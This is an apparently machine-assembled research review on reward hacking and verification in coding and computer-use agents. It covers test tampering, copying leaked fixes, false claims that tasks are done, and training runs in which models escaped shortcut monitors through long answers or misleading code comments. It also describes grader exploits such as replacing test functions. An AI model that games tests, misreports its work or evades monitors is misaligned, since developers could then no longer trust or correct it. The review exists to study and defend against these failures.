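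Finally, an average depends on the mix of tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of CheatBench's game tasks but in all of its complex reports and knowledge questions. The model's average would be 14.5% on a benchmark with nine games for every report, and 90.5% with the opposite mix. Gray Swan's average covers only 25 scenarios, so each contributes 4 percentage points, and a rate of 0.8% is possible only if the company ran the scenarios repeatedly or gave partial scores. Replacing a few scenarios with tasks like CheatBench's reports could raise every model's rate considerably.

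The differences within each benchmark are therefore more informative than the absolute rates. On Gray Swan's scenarios, the rates run from 0.8% to 62.8%, far too wide a range for the choice of scenarios alone to explain. Gray Swan has a possible conflict of interest because it sells private evaluations to AI developers, and OpenAI's Astra card includes security results from one of its benchmarks. The company says that it funds its public evaluations itself and keeps control of the findings, and it has a published policy on such conflicts. It also placed Nvidia's open-weight models among the worst reward hackers, despite partnering with Nvidia on 12 other benchmarks.

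### Outcome rewards within a whole training pipeline

These rates reflect everything the developer did, including penalties for cheating and changes to the training tasks. Like the shortcut rates on academic benchmarks, they can't be used to measure how much the reward for final results contributed.

Between Sonnet 3.7 and the Claude 4 models, Anthropic fixed training environments that were open to hacks, made the instructions more consistent with the reward, changed the reward itself, improved its monitoring and trained human reviewers to recognise hacks. Hacking on impossible tasks fell from 78% to 51%, and any combination of these changes could be responsible. Anthropic also ran the same evaluations throughout training as an early warning, so the developers could correct whatever raised the rate on those particular tests. OpenAI likewise attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes at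 every stage, from the composition of the pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning.

OpenAI tracked how often Astra's chain of thought considered how its work would be graded, rewarded or monitored. This became slightly more frequent over the course of training, as it had with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the size of the rise depended on the dataset. This suggests that something in the training makes models think more about the grader, which an agent must do before it can deliberately game it. The measurement doesn't show whether cheating rose, and it combines the effects of several incentives, because Astra's training penalised cheating as well as rewarding results.

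## Screen checking after actions in computer-use agents

Most harnesses automatically send a computer-use agent a new screenshot after every action, whereas a coding agent can skip its tests. The computer-use agent's checks fail when it acts as if the screenshot showed what it expected. Sometimes it carries on after a click that had no effect, often by clicking the same spot again, or declares a task done when the final state is wrong. Outcome rewards should discourage both faults, since both make attempts fail, but no known study has measured whether they do. The most detailed evidence comes from agents whose developers rewarded the screen check itself.

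### Repeated clicks and wrong endings in ordinary use

*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) documents both faults outside the laboratory. Eight blind people used an agent built on GPT-5 for three weeks in Word, Excel and ten other desktop applications. The researchers later ran the same 1,258 commands with four other models. GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the commands and partly completed another 34%.

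In one Excel task, an agent added a worksheet, did not recognise that it had finished, and kept pressing the button, which created more sheets. In Word, an agent asked to save a file as a PDF opened the export menu and selected PDF but never clicked the final Save button. When a user wanted custom margins, the agent wrongly reported that Word had no such option. A sighted user might notice these errors at a glance, but a screen reader user has to search for them.

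The researchers found what they call termination failures in 17.6% of GPT-5's partly completed tasks, and in 19.1% across all five models. The category covers stopping too early, repeating an action and continuing without effect, so these figures don't show how common each fault is. Repetition may be more of a problem on phones. Zhang, Xue and colleagues, whose agent is described below, cite a study of 1,265 task runs in which timeouts from repeated, ineffective actions made up 72.3% of failures.

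An agent that makes these mistakes may sincerely believe it has succeeded, unlike one that invents a missing invoice to complete an impossible task.

### What a check of the Save button compares

Suppose an agent has edited a letter and is about to click Save. The title bar shows a star next to the file name while there are unsaved changes. The agent predicts that the star will disappear, clicks, and compares the next screenshot with that prediction.

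| New screen | Likely meaning | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | the click missed, or the program is slow | wait briefly, then aim again |
| A dialog asks for a file name | the click worked, but the file isn't saved yet | enter a name and confirm |
| An error message reports a full disk | the save failed | free some space or tell the user |
| The star has gone | the program regards the file as saved | continue |

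The agent's prediction determines which failures the check can reveal. If the agent had predicted only that the screen would change, it would have counted the dialog and the error message as successes.

An agent can also judge the screen correctly and then choose a bad next step. Most of the measurements below score only the next step, so they are indirect evidence of how well the agent judged the screen.

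### How VeriGUI predicts, judges and acts

*Don't Act Blindly* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, April 2026) describes VeriGUI, a phone agent that checks at every step whether its previous action had the expected effect. At each step, the agent writes its reasoning, a verdict on its previous action, its next action, and a prediction of how that action will change the screen. The prediction is kept in the agent's history, and at the next step the agent compares it with the new screen, giving the verdict SUCCESS if they match and NO_CHANGE if they don't. The agent receives only the current screenshot, so it can't compare the new screen with an earlier image.

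Training on live phones is slow, so the researchers simulated failures using recorded demonstrations. They paired the screen from before an action with a history that listed the action as already taken. The correct response is NO_CHANGE, followed by an action that corrects the failure. GPT-4o wrote the failed actions, choosing from five kinds of mistake. Slightly misplaced taps made up 30%, and the rest were wrong types of action, wrong targets, needless waits and taps on empty parts of the screen.

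In one example, a user wants to hear a sleep recording in an audio app. According to the history, the agent waited five seconds for the recording to start, but the screen still shows the search page. The agent should report that nothing changed and type the recording's name into the search bar.

The researchers first fine-tuned two models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of 70% successful steps and 30% simulated failures. They then trained them with GRPO on examples of the same two kinds, sampling six responses to each. The reward for a response was

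R = R_act + 0.5·R_eff + 0.5·R_ver

R_act is +1 if the action matches the reference action and −1 if it doesn't. R_eff measures how closely the predicted effect matches a description by GPT-4o, and it counts only if the action is right. R_ver is the reward for the verdict:

- +1 for a correct verdict
- −0.5 for a miss, where the agent reports no change although its action worked
- −2 for a false belief in success

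These unequal penalties determine how sure the agent should be before it reports success. If it thinks its last action worked with probability c, the expected reward is c − 2(1 − c), or 3c − 2, for answering SUCCESS and (1 − c) − 0.5c, or 1 − 1.5c, for answering NO_CHANGE. SUCCESS is therefore better only when c is above two-thirds, whereas equal penalties would put the threshold at one half. The penalties also discourage the agent from always answering SUCCESS, which would average 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 on a mixture with 30% failures, compared with 1 for a perfect judge.

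### Recovery at each stage of training

To test recovery, the researchers built new failures the same way from recordings not used in training. They counted how often the agent's next action matched the reference action and how often it repeated the failed action. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Correct recovery | Repeats the failed action | Correct action on ordinary steps |
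|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 35.0% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Fine-tuning on successes only | 29.7% | 30.4% | 42.6% |
| Fine-tuning with 30% failures | 45.5% | 26.5% | 41.7% |
| Then GRPO with the action reward | 44.9% | 25.5% | 42.9% |
| GRPO with action and verification rewards | 48.1% | 25.4% | 44.2% |
| GRPO with all three rewards | 51.1% | 24.3% | 46.6% |

Fine-tuning on successes made the model better at ordinary steps but worse at recovering from failed actions. Every previous action in those examples had worked, so they did not train the model to notice when one had failed. Adding examples of failures raised the recovery rate by 15.8 percentage points. The rate was only 30.3% when failures made up 10% of the examples, and it was no higher when they made up 50% than when they made up 30%.

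Reinforcement learning added less. The action reward alone produced no gain, even though the reference action in a simulated failure is the recovery itself, so the agent was rewarded for exactly what the test measures. Also rewarding the verdict raised recovery to 48.1%, and rewarding the predicted effect raised it to 51.1%.

It is unclear how the verification reward helped. An agent that noticed more failures should repeat fewer failed actions, but the repetition rate hardly changed, from 25.5% to 25.4%. Accuracy figures for the verdicts would settle the question, but Zhang and colleagues report none. The cause of the last gain is also unclear. The agent earns the effect reward only when its action is right, so this increases the reward for right actions as well as encouraging good predictions.

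### What the VeriGUI results leave open

None of these conditions used an outcome reward, which would depend on whether the whole task succeeded. The action reward scores agreement with one reference step. The 44.9% figure therefore doesn't show how rewarding final success would affect screen checking.

Matching a reference step is also a doubtful measure of good behaviour. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that several actions may be correct on the same screen, while the demonstration contains only one. It also found that scores on individual recorded steps can be weak predictors of success in live tasks. If an agent's click on Save misses and it uses a keyboard shortcut instead, a reward based on the demonstrated click counts the shortcut as an error.

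The combined VeriGUI reward even gives more weight to matching the reference action than to judging correctly whether the last action worked. An agent that wrongly believes its last tap worked but happens to choose the reference action can receive up to +0.5, while one that spots the failure but chooses a different remedy receives −0.5. The test may have the same problem. GPT-5.1 repeated the failed action in 11.0% of cases, the lowest rate of any model, yet its recovery score was only 21.9%. Some of its other actions may have been reasonable, although it also often tapped the wrong place on ordinary steps.

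All the simulated failures, in both training and the test, leave the screen unchanged. None of them resembles the unexpected file-name dialog or the full disk in the Save example, and NO_CHANGE would describe either one poorly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their robustness test doesn't cover wrong pages, partial changes or crashes.

The simulation may also let an agent recognise some failures from the action alone, without looking at the screen. In the failure examples, GPT-4o wrote a deliberately wrong action into the history, while the actions in the successful examples came from demonstrations, so the wrong actions could look odd. Failure examples that pair a correct action with an unchanged screen would rule this out.

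Recovery looks less impressive in results on whole tasks. In the simulated version, a right action leads to the next recorded screen, a wrong one leaves the screen unchanged, and the agent has twice as many steps as the demonstration took. The share of tasks that the 3-billion-parameter model completed only by recovering from an error stayed almost flat, at 3.3% after fine-tuning on successes, 3.3% after adding failures and 3.4% after full training. Overall completion rose from 10.0% to 16.7% across these stages because the model made fewer errors. It also recovered faster, averaging 1.25 extra steps per completed task instead of 3.33. The completion rates are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which is consistent with a test of only 30 tasks. If so, each recovery share represents a single task.

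VeriGUI did improve in live software, where it could encounter other kinds of failure. The 7-billion-parameter version completed 25.1% of tasks on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of real phone apps, compared with 14.9% for its base model. On the web tasks of MiniWoB++, it completed 59.7%, compared with 47.0%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training teaches the model a general habit of checking its work. But they tested the training stages and rewards separately only on recorded data, so ordinary practice with demonstrations could account for much of the live improvement.

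### Teaching an agent when it has finished

An agent that notices when a click has failed may still not know when to stop. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, worked on this problem with Holo3-35B-A3B, a computer-use model with 35 billion parameters. On a copy of the freelance marketplace Fiverr, the model usually placed the required order, but sometimes kept going afterwards and placed another.

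Their completion verifier is another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which receives the task and the current screenshot. It reports whether the task is complete, gives its evidence and recommends the next action. During training it also scores each of the agent's steps, with 1 for progress and 0 for acting after the task is complete. The training update then minimises

L = GRPO(A) + σ(−A/τ)·BC(a*)

where A is the step's advantage and BC(a*) is an imitation loss, which falls as the agent becomes more likely to take the verifier's recommended action a*. The function σ turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1, and τ controls how sharply that weight changes. The first term makes poorly scored actions less likely. The other teaches the agent what to do instead, and matters most on the steps where the agent did worst.

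Sahu and Pandey tested the updated agent on 34 new screens where the verifier judged that it should stop. The original agent stopped on none of them. After the update, it stopped on an average of 97% across five training runs. Sahu and Pandey then trained the agent with each part of the update alone.

| Training | Stops when the verifier recommends it |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Reward term alone | 0% |
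| Imitation term alone | 100% |
| Both terms | 97% |

The reward term failed because the agent never tried stopping on these screens. The original model gave the stop command an average probability of roughly one in 800,000 per token, so training had no stops to reinforce. The agent learned to avoid the harmful second click, but it scrolled or clicked elsewhere instead. An outcome reward would also have no stops to reinforce.

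The 97% figure shows that the agent learned the verifier's recommendation, not that it can tell a finished task from an unfinished one. Every test screen called for a stop, so an agent that always stopped would have scored 100%. The updated agent, trained on only eight examples, did stop on some unfinished tasks. The researchers' remedy is a gate that accepts a stop only if the verifier agrees. In a small comparison, four possible verifiers approved none of 14 unfinished screens, but the weakest approved neither of the two finished ones.

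The improvement didn't carry over to whole orders. The original and updated agents each completed two of five, as graded by a program that read the site's database. The original agent never ordered too much in those attempts, so the update had no such error to correct. A separate experiment with three batches of training data and eight runs per batch gave a lower average stopping rate of 79%.

Such variation is a reason for caution about small differences reported elsewhere in this field. Sahu and Pandey estimate that, for actions that require precise clicks, a single pair of runs would make a true 7.7-point improvement look like a decline at least a third of the time. VeriGUI's reward comparisons depend on differences of about three points and have no published error ranges. Its much larger training set may have made its results more stable, but only repeated runs could show that.

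### The price of a wrong stop

Developers can also use the reward to influence when an agent stops. With only an outcome reward, an agent that stops on a wrong result gets 0, the same as one that runs out of steps. An agent that sees no way forward therefore loses nothing by declaring success. If it might still find and fix an error, it should look again before stopping. With the invented values from the earlier one-check model, another look raises the expected reward if the agent is less than 87.5% sure it has finished.

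An image-editing experiment shows how easily an extra reward can upset this balance. In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model edits a picture over several rounds and can declare it done after any of them. The researchers trained the same starting model twice, with the same prompts and random seed, for 500 updates each. In one run, the model lost 0.5 for declaring a wrong picture done and gained nothing extra for declaring a correct one done. In the other, it also received a bonus for stopping correctly and a penalty for editing a picture that was already right.

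The bonus lowered the break-even confidence for stopping from 100% to 50%, and the model began to give up on pictures it could still have repaired. Of its 116 final failures, 112 were wrong pictures it had declared done. Its accuracy was 79%, compared with 82% without the bonus.

The three-point difference in accuracy comes from one run per condition, so it could be noise, but the premature stops follow directly from the incentive. A bonus for finishing a desktop task promptly could also make agents stop too early. The experiment's design would suit research on computer-use agents, since it changed the incentive to stop while keeping the model and tasks fixed.

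### Agents trained mainly on final results

Developers have trained several computer-use agents largely on whether they complete tasks. Their reports contain clues about checking but no counts of it.

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a ByteDance agent that learned from live websites, applications and games. Its reward depended mainly on the final result, and a judge model assessed the result when no program could grade the task. In some settings the developers added length penalties and rewards for correct formatting to discourage the agent from stopping too early or trying endlessly. Reinforcement learning raised its score on OSWorld from 43.0% to 47.5% and on AndroidWorld from 64.6% to 73.3%.

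On tasks with graphical interfaces, the agent wrote less reasoning per step as training went on. In general web tasks, it also took fewer steps while its reward rose. The developers suggest that once the agent could predict the right action, it had less need to deliberate or explore. In games, its reasoning grew longer at each new level of difficulty and shrank as it mastered the level. This resembles Hanna and Corrado's result that a learner stops thinking once it knows what to do.

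Less reasoning could mean fewer checks, or the agent might have dropped repetitive descriptions while still comparing the screen with what it expected. Fewer steps could come from better clicks, fewer second looks or earlier stops. The length penalties may also have contributed. The OSWorld score kept rising when the developers allowed more steps at test time, so training hadn't removed the agent's ability to benefit from extra steps. They didn't record how many of those steps were checks.

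*ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward. Every correctly formatted action that contributed to a solved task received 1, and every action in a failed attempt received 0. A sensible second look at the screen therefore received no reward if the agent later failed for another reason. Imitation training brought a 14-billion-parameter model to 31.9% on OSWorld, and a first round of reinforcement learning raised this to 42.0%. After a short return to imitation to encourage exploration, a second round reached 45.8%. The paper sorts the finished agent's errors by type but doesn't report how often the agent waited, looked again or stopped too soon before and after training.

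By design, outcome-based rewards don't depend on whether an agent checks its work. *OS-Themis* (2026), a system that grades attempts for use as rewards, instructs its judge not to fail a task solely because the agent omitted a verification step. This is fair to an agent that got the task right, but it means checking is rewarded only when it improves the result.

The finished agents' habits do not show the effect of the reward either. UI-TARS-7B, an agent from an earlier generation of the same family, repeated failed actions in 13.4% of cases in the VeriGUI test, the lowest rate among the open models. However, *UI-TARS* (2025) describes training the final version on pairs of good and bad responses that annotators prepared to teach reflection. For UI-TARS-2, annotators watched the agent work and replaced its poor actions with better ones before reinforcement learning began. Either method could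 have taught an agent to notice its mistakes.

In their survey of reinforcement learning for graphical interfaces, Hu and colleagues see early signs that structured rewards can, in some settings, produce reasoning that looks like deliberation, including verification and backtracking. Structured rewards can cover much more than the final result, however. No before-and-after count of screen checks has turned up for a 2026 successor to UI-TARS-2 or ComputerRL.

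### An experiment on outcome rewards and screen checks

No known study isolates the effect of an outcome reward on screen checking. Researchers could isolate it by training copies of one model on the same live desktop tasks, with a program that inspects the final state. One group would receive only the outcome reward, and another would also receive a reward for judging each action correctly. A comparison group would imitate the starting model's successful attempts, to show how much of any change comes from extra practice alone.

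The training environment would have to make some actions fail. If every click works, checking adds little, and an outcome reward may weaken the habit for good reason. The failure rate can be low, because if 2% of actions fail independently, 64% of 50-action attempts will contain at least one failure. Repeating the experiment with no added failures would show whether the reward alone encourages checking or whether the agent also needs failures to detect.

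To test whether an agent checks the screen after acting, researchers could give it the same history twice, once with a screen that shows the expected effect and once with a screen that doesn't. If the agent chooses the same next action both times, it isn't using the screen. Counting screenshots wouldn't measure this, because the harness supplies them automatically. The history should contain a correct action, so that nothing in the text reveals the failure, and the altered screens should include unexpected dialogs and error messages as well as unchanged windows. Researchers could test stopping the same way, by comparing how often the agent stops on finished and unfinished versions of a task. They could also record how often it waits for a slow page or reopens a file to confirm that it was saved.

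The main obstacle is the number of training runs required. Sahu and Pandey estimate that five per condition are enough to show that a large effect exists. Distinguishing two methods whose success rates differ by 18 points would take about 46 per condition for actions as variable as precise clicks. Stopping varied less in their experiments, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 with all sources of variation combined. By the same calculation, it would need about 30 runs per condition, so it may be the more practical habit to study first.

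## Making the final reward harder to game

Developers can reduce an agent's incentive to fake results by making the final reward depend more closely on whether the agent did the task. This doesn't require scoring intermediate steps. For coding agents, it mostly means protecting and improving the tests. For computer-use agents, it means judging an attempt by the resulting state of the computer and relying less on the agent's own account.

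### Protecting the tests

An agent that rewrites a failing test may score 1 if the grader runs the tests in the agent's own folder. The basic defence, as in the login example, is for the grader to apply the patch to a fresh copy of the project and run its own tests. That copy should be in a container the agent has never touched. Ye and colleagues' hidden verifier for *CodeMidas* worked on this principle. It also helps if the grader doesn't depend on a particular harness. *Intern-S2-Preview* describes a training framework that separates the harness from the task, so that different agents go through the same verification. But this alone doesn't isolate the grader, which could still run in a container the agent has altered.

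A fresh container isn't enough either, because the grader has to run the agent's code. In *Steering RL Training*, the model's code replaced the test function inside the grading program. This was possible because the program defined the tests first and then ran the model's code, a mistake the researchers think developers could easily make in real environments. A safer grader runs the submitted code in one process and compares its outputs in another. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites work from UC Berkeley that found 45 exploits of poor process isolation across eight major agent benchmarks.

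The patch may also contain altered tests, so before grading, the program should overwrite the project's test files with saved originals. It should also delete any new files the test runner would load automatically, such as the configuration file that made failing tests appear to pass in Anthropic's experiment. It can't reset everything, though, because a legitimate repair may need to change a setting or add a software package.

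These measures remove the reward for tampering, but the agent may still tamper. *The Verification Horizon* describes a review in which Qwen-Turbo tampered with the evaluation software in 8.3% of attempts, even though only 41.5% of those attempts passed, compared with an average of 60.0%.

Leaked solutions need separate safeguards, because an agent that copies the official repair submits a patch that works. The Qwen Team deletes commits (saved changes in the project's history) dated after the original pull request, and cuts off network access for tasks that don't need it. Qwen-Turbo still searched the project history in 21.1% of attempts, but these passed slightly less often than average. It looked for the fix outside the project in 7.0% of attempts, and 61.7% of those passed. Some tasks need network access, so developers can't block these outside searches completely.

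### Finding tests that accept wrong patches

Even a well-protected test can accept bad work. To measure how often this happens, Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and ran them against each task's tests. In the first round, wrong patches passed the tests for nine tasks. In two more rounds, the model received feedback on why its earlier patches had failed, and wrong patches passed for another five tasks.

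At least 14 of the 49 tasks, or 29%, would therefore reward a wrong patch. The sample is small, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 42%, and all 14 tasks came from two of the benchmark's 12 projects. In R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, a single wrong patch per task passed the tests on 4 of 16 usable tasks.

An attacker trying to write wrong patches can find weaknesses that ordinary agents never exploit. Rajan therefore looked at the published results of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Their pass rates averaged 14.1 points higher on the 14 weak tasks than on the other 35, after adjusting for programmers' difficulty ratings. Weak tests letting wrong patches through could explain this gap, but models may also find those two projects easier for other reasons, such as having seen more of their code. The narrow confidence interval (11.8 to 16.5) doesn't address this, because it is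 calculated as if the submissions were independent evidence, even though they all attempted the same 49 tasks.

Repairing weak tests was harder than finding them. Rajan had a language model write extra tests for 11 tasks that needed repair, and a second model judged that these would reject the wrong patches on 10 of them. But when Rajan ran the new tests on the correct patches, 65 of 105 failed. One test expected a Django function that encodes special characters to decode them. Under an outcome reward that used this test, every correct patch would have scored zero.

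Rajan then added a step that discards any test the correct patch fails and asks the model for a replacement. This repaired 9 of the 11 tasks. However, the procedure still relies on a model's prediction of whether each new test would catch the wrong patch. Running the test on the wrong patch as well would show whether it does.

The Qwen Team also looks for tests that don't match the written task. A reviewer agent explores the project, reads the tests and decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests measure what the instructions ask for. It is meant to catch problems such as instructions that refer to a private Slack discussion, or tests that require a spelling mistake from the original code. When the team compared the agent's decisions with human labels, it found that judging the tests was harder than judging the instructions. With access to the correct patch, the agent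 reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 81% on whether the tests matched the instructions and 91% on whether the instructions were clear.

Faulty tasks were much more common among those the model never solved. The filter may therefore also reduce reward hacking, by removing tasks that the model can't pass honestly. Training on the filtered tasks improved Qwen-Turbo's scores on two variants of SWE-bench and left its score on SWE-bench Verified about the same.

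### A monitor for shortcuts

Tests check only the finished patch, so they can't detect whether the agent copied it. The Qwen Team added a monitor that compares the whole attempt, including commands, network requests and opened files, with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request. When an attempt matches a pattern, the training program reduces its reward.

At regular intervals during training, a reviewing agent examines a sample of recent attempts, focusing on those that passed or that triggered the monitor, and the team adds any recurring shortcut to the list of forbidden shortcuts. The final result still earns the reward, but the agent no longer benefits from using a forbidden shortcut to reach it.

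*The Verification Horizon* compares Qwen-Turbo after reinforcement learning with and without this monitor. The figures below are averages over SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro. The totals are the sums of the first two rows.

| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
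| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Used a flagged shortcut, whether or not it passed | 37.76% | 1.31% |

The total pass rate fell by 7.7 points, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. Without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high late in training while the share of clean solutions dropped sharply.

Clean solutions rose because the monitored model made honest attempts at many more tasks, while succeeding at about the same rate. Among attempts with no flagged shortcut, about 61% passed with the monitor and 65% without it. This comparison is rough, because the unmonitored model may have tended to take shortcuts on tasks it found harder.

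One weakness of the experiment is that the same monitor supplied the penalties and measured the results. If the agent learned a shortcut that wasn't on the list, the attempt would count as clean. The regular reviews reduce this risk, but a separate check by people who didn't know which model produced each attempt would be more convincing. The monitor can also be too strict. It fails an agent that opens the original pull request but then writes its own repair, so the 40.22% figure may understate how many tasks the unmonitored model could solve.

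### Penalising or discarding flagged attempts

*Steering RL Training* studies monitors in more detail. The only flaw in its training environment is that the test function can be replaced, so the researchers could tell exactly which attempts were hacks. They ran each condition three times. They tested two interventions that act when the monitor flags an attempt. The *penalty* subtracts an amount equal to the reward for a correct answer, and *screening* leaves the attempt out of the training update.

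With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept hacking at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. The models also solved more problems than a model trained without the flaw, which the researchers couldn't explain. Screening was slightly less effective because it removed only attempts that passed by hacking. Attempts that replaced the test function but also solved the problem were still used in the training update, so the habit of replacing the function kept growing.

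The researchers then tried two more realistic monitors: a *probe*, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe was about 80% accurate during training, and Haiku only about 50%. Penalties based on either monitor still prevented hacking from taking hold. Under screening, hacking emerged in one of three runs with the probe and two of three with Haiku.

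The researchers tested five monitors, two of them with deliberately added errors. Across all five, hacking ended above 20% in four of the 15 screening runs and one of the 15 penalty runs. This favours penalties, but there were too few runs to be sure.

At 50% accuracy, Haiku still caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks, and most of its mistakes were honest attempts it wrongly flagged. These false alarms hurt training, and models trained with less accurate monitors solved fewer problems. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening scored 2.3 points higher than those trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3), probably because a model learns to avoid good code when an honest attempt is wrongly penalised but learns nothing from one that is screened out.

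### How large the penalty must be

One of the failed runs shows why a monitor that catches 90% of hacks may not be enough. In this experiment, passing the tests earned 3 points and correct formatting earned 0.5. An undetected hack therefore earned 3.5, and a detected one earned 0.5 after the penalty of 3. The average hack earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest but wrong answer earned only 0.5, so hacking was still better than failing honestly, and hacking took hold in this run.

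Under the earlier condition, a shortcut spreads when it passes more often than honest work (g > s). A monitor that catches 90% of hacks effectively lowers g from nearly 1 to 0.1, but hacking still passes more often than honest work on any problem the model solves less than 10% of the time. The untrained model solved about 20% of the training problems on average, so hacking was less likely to pass than honest work overall but more likely to pass on the hardest problems. This may be why the same set-up suppressed hacking in some runs and failed to in another.

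A larger penalty would solve the problem. If the monitor catches a share c of hacks, the penalty has to exceed 3/c, or about 3.33 when c is 0.9. The researchers suggest a penalty of 4, which lowers the average reward for a hack to −0.1. They also note that a larger penalty would make each false alarm more harmful.

Each run's outcome also depended heavily on chance. Most runs ended either with almost no hacking or with a rate between 40% and 60%. Penalties based on the monitor with 90% accuracy produced an average hacking rate of 15% across three runs, only one of which learned to hack. A developer who trained only once could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the method.

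### Models that exploit the monitor's errors

A model under training can learn to evade the monitor instead of learning to stop hacking the reward. In runs where hacking became common, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points over training. In the other runs, it fell only slightly or rose.

In the clearest example, a run used Haiku to screen attempts for hacks. Haiku was less accurate on long answers, and during this run the model's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, far longer than in any other run. Haiku began to flag nearly every attempt, which left very few for the training update. Almost all of those were hacks Haiku had missed, so the model learned mainly from them.

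In a run that used the probe for screening, the model wrote more comments in its code, including some that described the code falsely. These were more common in hacks that the probe missed. The researchers used another language model to look for the differences, and they describe this finding as speculative. Neither example proves that the model changed its answers because doing so fooled the monitor. But training would reinforce any feature that helped a hack escape detection, even if the model had no representation of the monitor.

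The Qwen Team's regular reviews are one response to this problem, since they update the monitor as the model changes. They should work best against shortcuts that leave visible traces, such as a visit to a web page. They would help less with a change that makes the monitor's reading less reliable.

### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

*Inoculation prompting* allows hacking during training instead of trying to prevent it. The developer states in the training prompt that the shortcut is acceptable or even wanted, then removes this instruction after training. If the model learns to hack only when it has permission, it should stop once the permission is gone.

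The researchers tried several such prompts. In one, they told the model that its sole objective was to pass the tests. In another, they said that the exercise was meant to find weaknesses in the training environment and asked the model to exploit any it noticed. In a third, they explained exactly how to replace the test function.

The results were much less reliable than with penalties. Without the special prompt, some models hacked rarely and others hacked almost all the time. Combining the instruction to pass the tests with the explanation of the flaw protected best, but it also reduced the model's ability to solve problems the most. This combination also requires the developer to know about the flaw, and a developer who knows about it could usually just fix it.

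Earlier research by Anthropic found that inoculation prompting stopped reward hacking from leading to broader misconduct. *Steering RL Training* measured whether the hacking itself persisted, so it doesn't contradict this finding. A developer might reasonably use inoculation to limit the damage from flaws they don't know about, and rely on better graders to stop the hacking.

### Grading work that has no tests

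Tests can't fully cover some coding tasks. A web page can run without errors and still look wrong, or have a menu that doesn't open. The Qwen Team compared a judge that uses the page with judges that read the code or looked at fixed screenshots. The interactive judge plans a series of clicks and keystrokes, runs them in a real browser and scores the recorded results.

With the static judges, models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores without improving the page. Code length stayed stable with the interactive judge, and the pages scored higher on test tasks. A judge that only reads the code can give a long stylesheet a high score, while an interactive judge can check whether the page's menu opens.

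For everyday programming work, the team relied on the people who set the tasks to verify the results. It collected 125,528 conversations between the company's engineers and a coding assistant, and had a model label each of the engineers' replies as approval, rejection or neither. After the opening messages, 20.0% of replies were negative, 3.5% were positive and the rest were neutral. Training on this feedback improved the model on five internal benchmarks. But an engineer who hasn't yet noticed a false claim of success may move on to the next request, which counts as a sign of approval under the labelling guidelines.

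### Judges that believe the agent

Computer-use tasks raise the same problem more often, because writing a grading script for every application takes a lot of work. Developers therefore often ask a model to judge an attempt from a record of the agent's actions, its written reasoning and some screenshots.

Suppose the agent clicks Save, a dialog opens for the file name, and the agent stops there with the message "The letter has been saved." If the judge relies on the message, the attempt scores 1, and training reinforces both the unfinished save and the false claim. Checking the last screenshot doesn't always expose the error, because an open letter can look much the same whether or not the file is on disk.

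*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 attempts at tasks on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people independently labelled each attempt, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the human labels 89.7% of the time. But every judge's most common error was marking an incomplete task as complete, and this made up two-thirds of all errors.

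The researchers also selected 284 hard cases, mostly attempts on which the human labellers had disagreed. In many of them, the agent had failed but claimed success in its closing message. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7% on the 284 cases, the same score a judge would get by rejecting every attempt.

Judges relied more on the agent's text than on the screenshots. Removing the descriptions of its actions and reasoning changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing the selection of screenshots changed only 5% to 7%, about as many as change when the same judge is run twice. Some of this reliance is reasonable, since a record of actions is evidence. When Sun and colleagues removed only the stated reasoning and kept the actions, 11.6% of verdicts changed.

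The earlier rule for random errors gives an estimate of the effect on training. It multiplies the gain from good behaviour by the judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. Qwen3-VL-30B, an inexpensive judge, accepted 99.8% of successful attempts but also 53.7% of failed ones, so checking would raise the agent's reward by less than half as much as it would with a perfect judge. On the hard cases it accepted 98.8% of successes and 98.5% of failures, so the reward would give the agent almost nothing to learn from. However, the judge's errors aren't random, and if a confident closing message makes it more likely to accept a failure, the agent can learn to write such messages.

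Better judges are expensive. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100 to judge the 1,019 attempts, or 10 cents each, and a large training run needs millions of verdicts. Sun and colleagues trained cheaper judges on attempts where several strong models agreed. The larger one scored 62.7% on the hard cases, so it still made many of the same mistakes.

### Training against a judge

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent using a judge's verdicts as the reward. OSWorld's own grading scripts checked the same attempts during training without affecting the reward. The table shows how many points the pass rate rose under each grader in 75 training steps, averaged over three groups of tasks.

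| Source of the reward | Rise according to that source | Rise according to the grading scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Grading scripts | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 |

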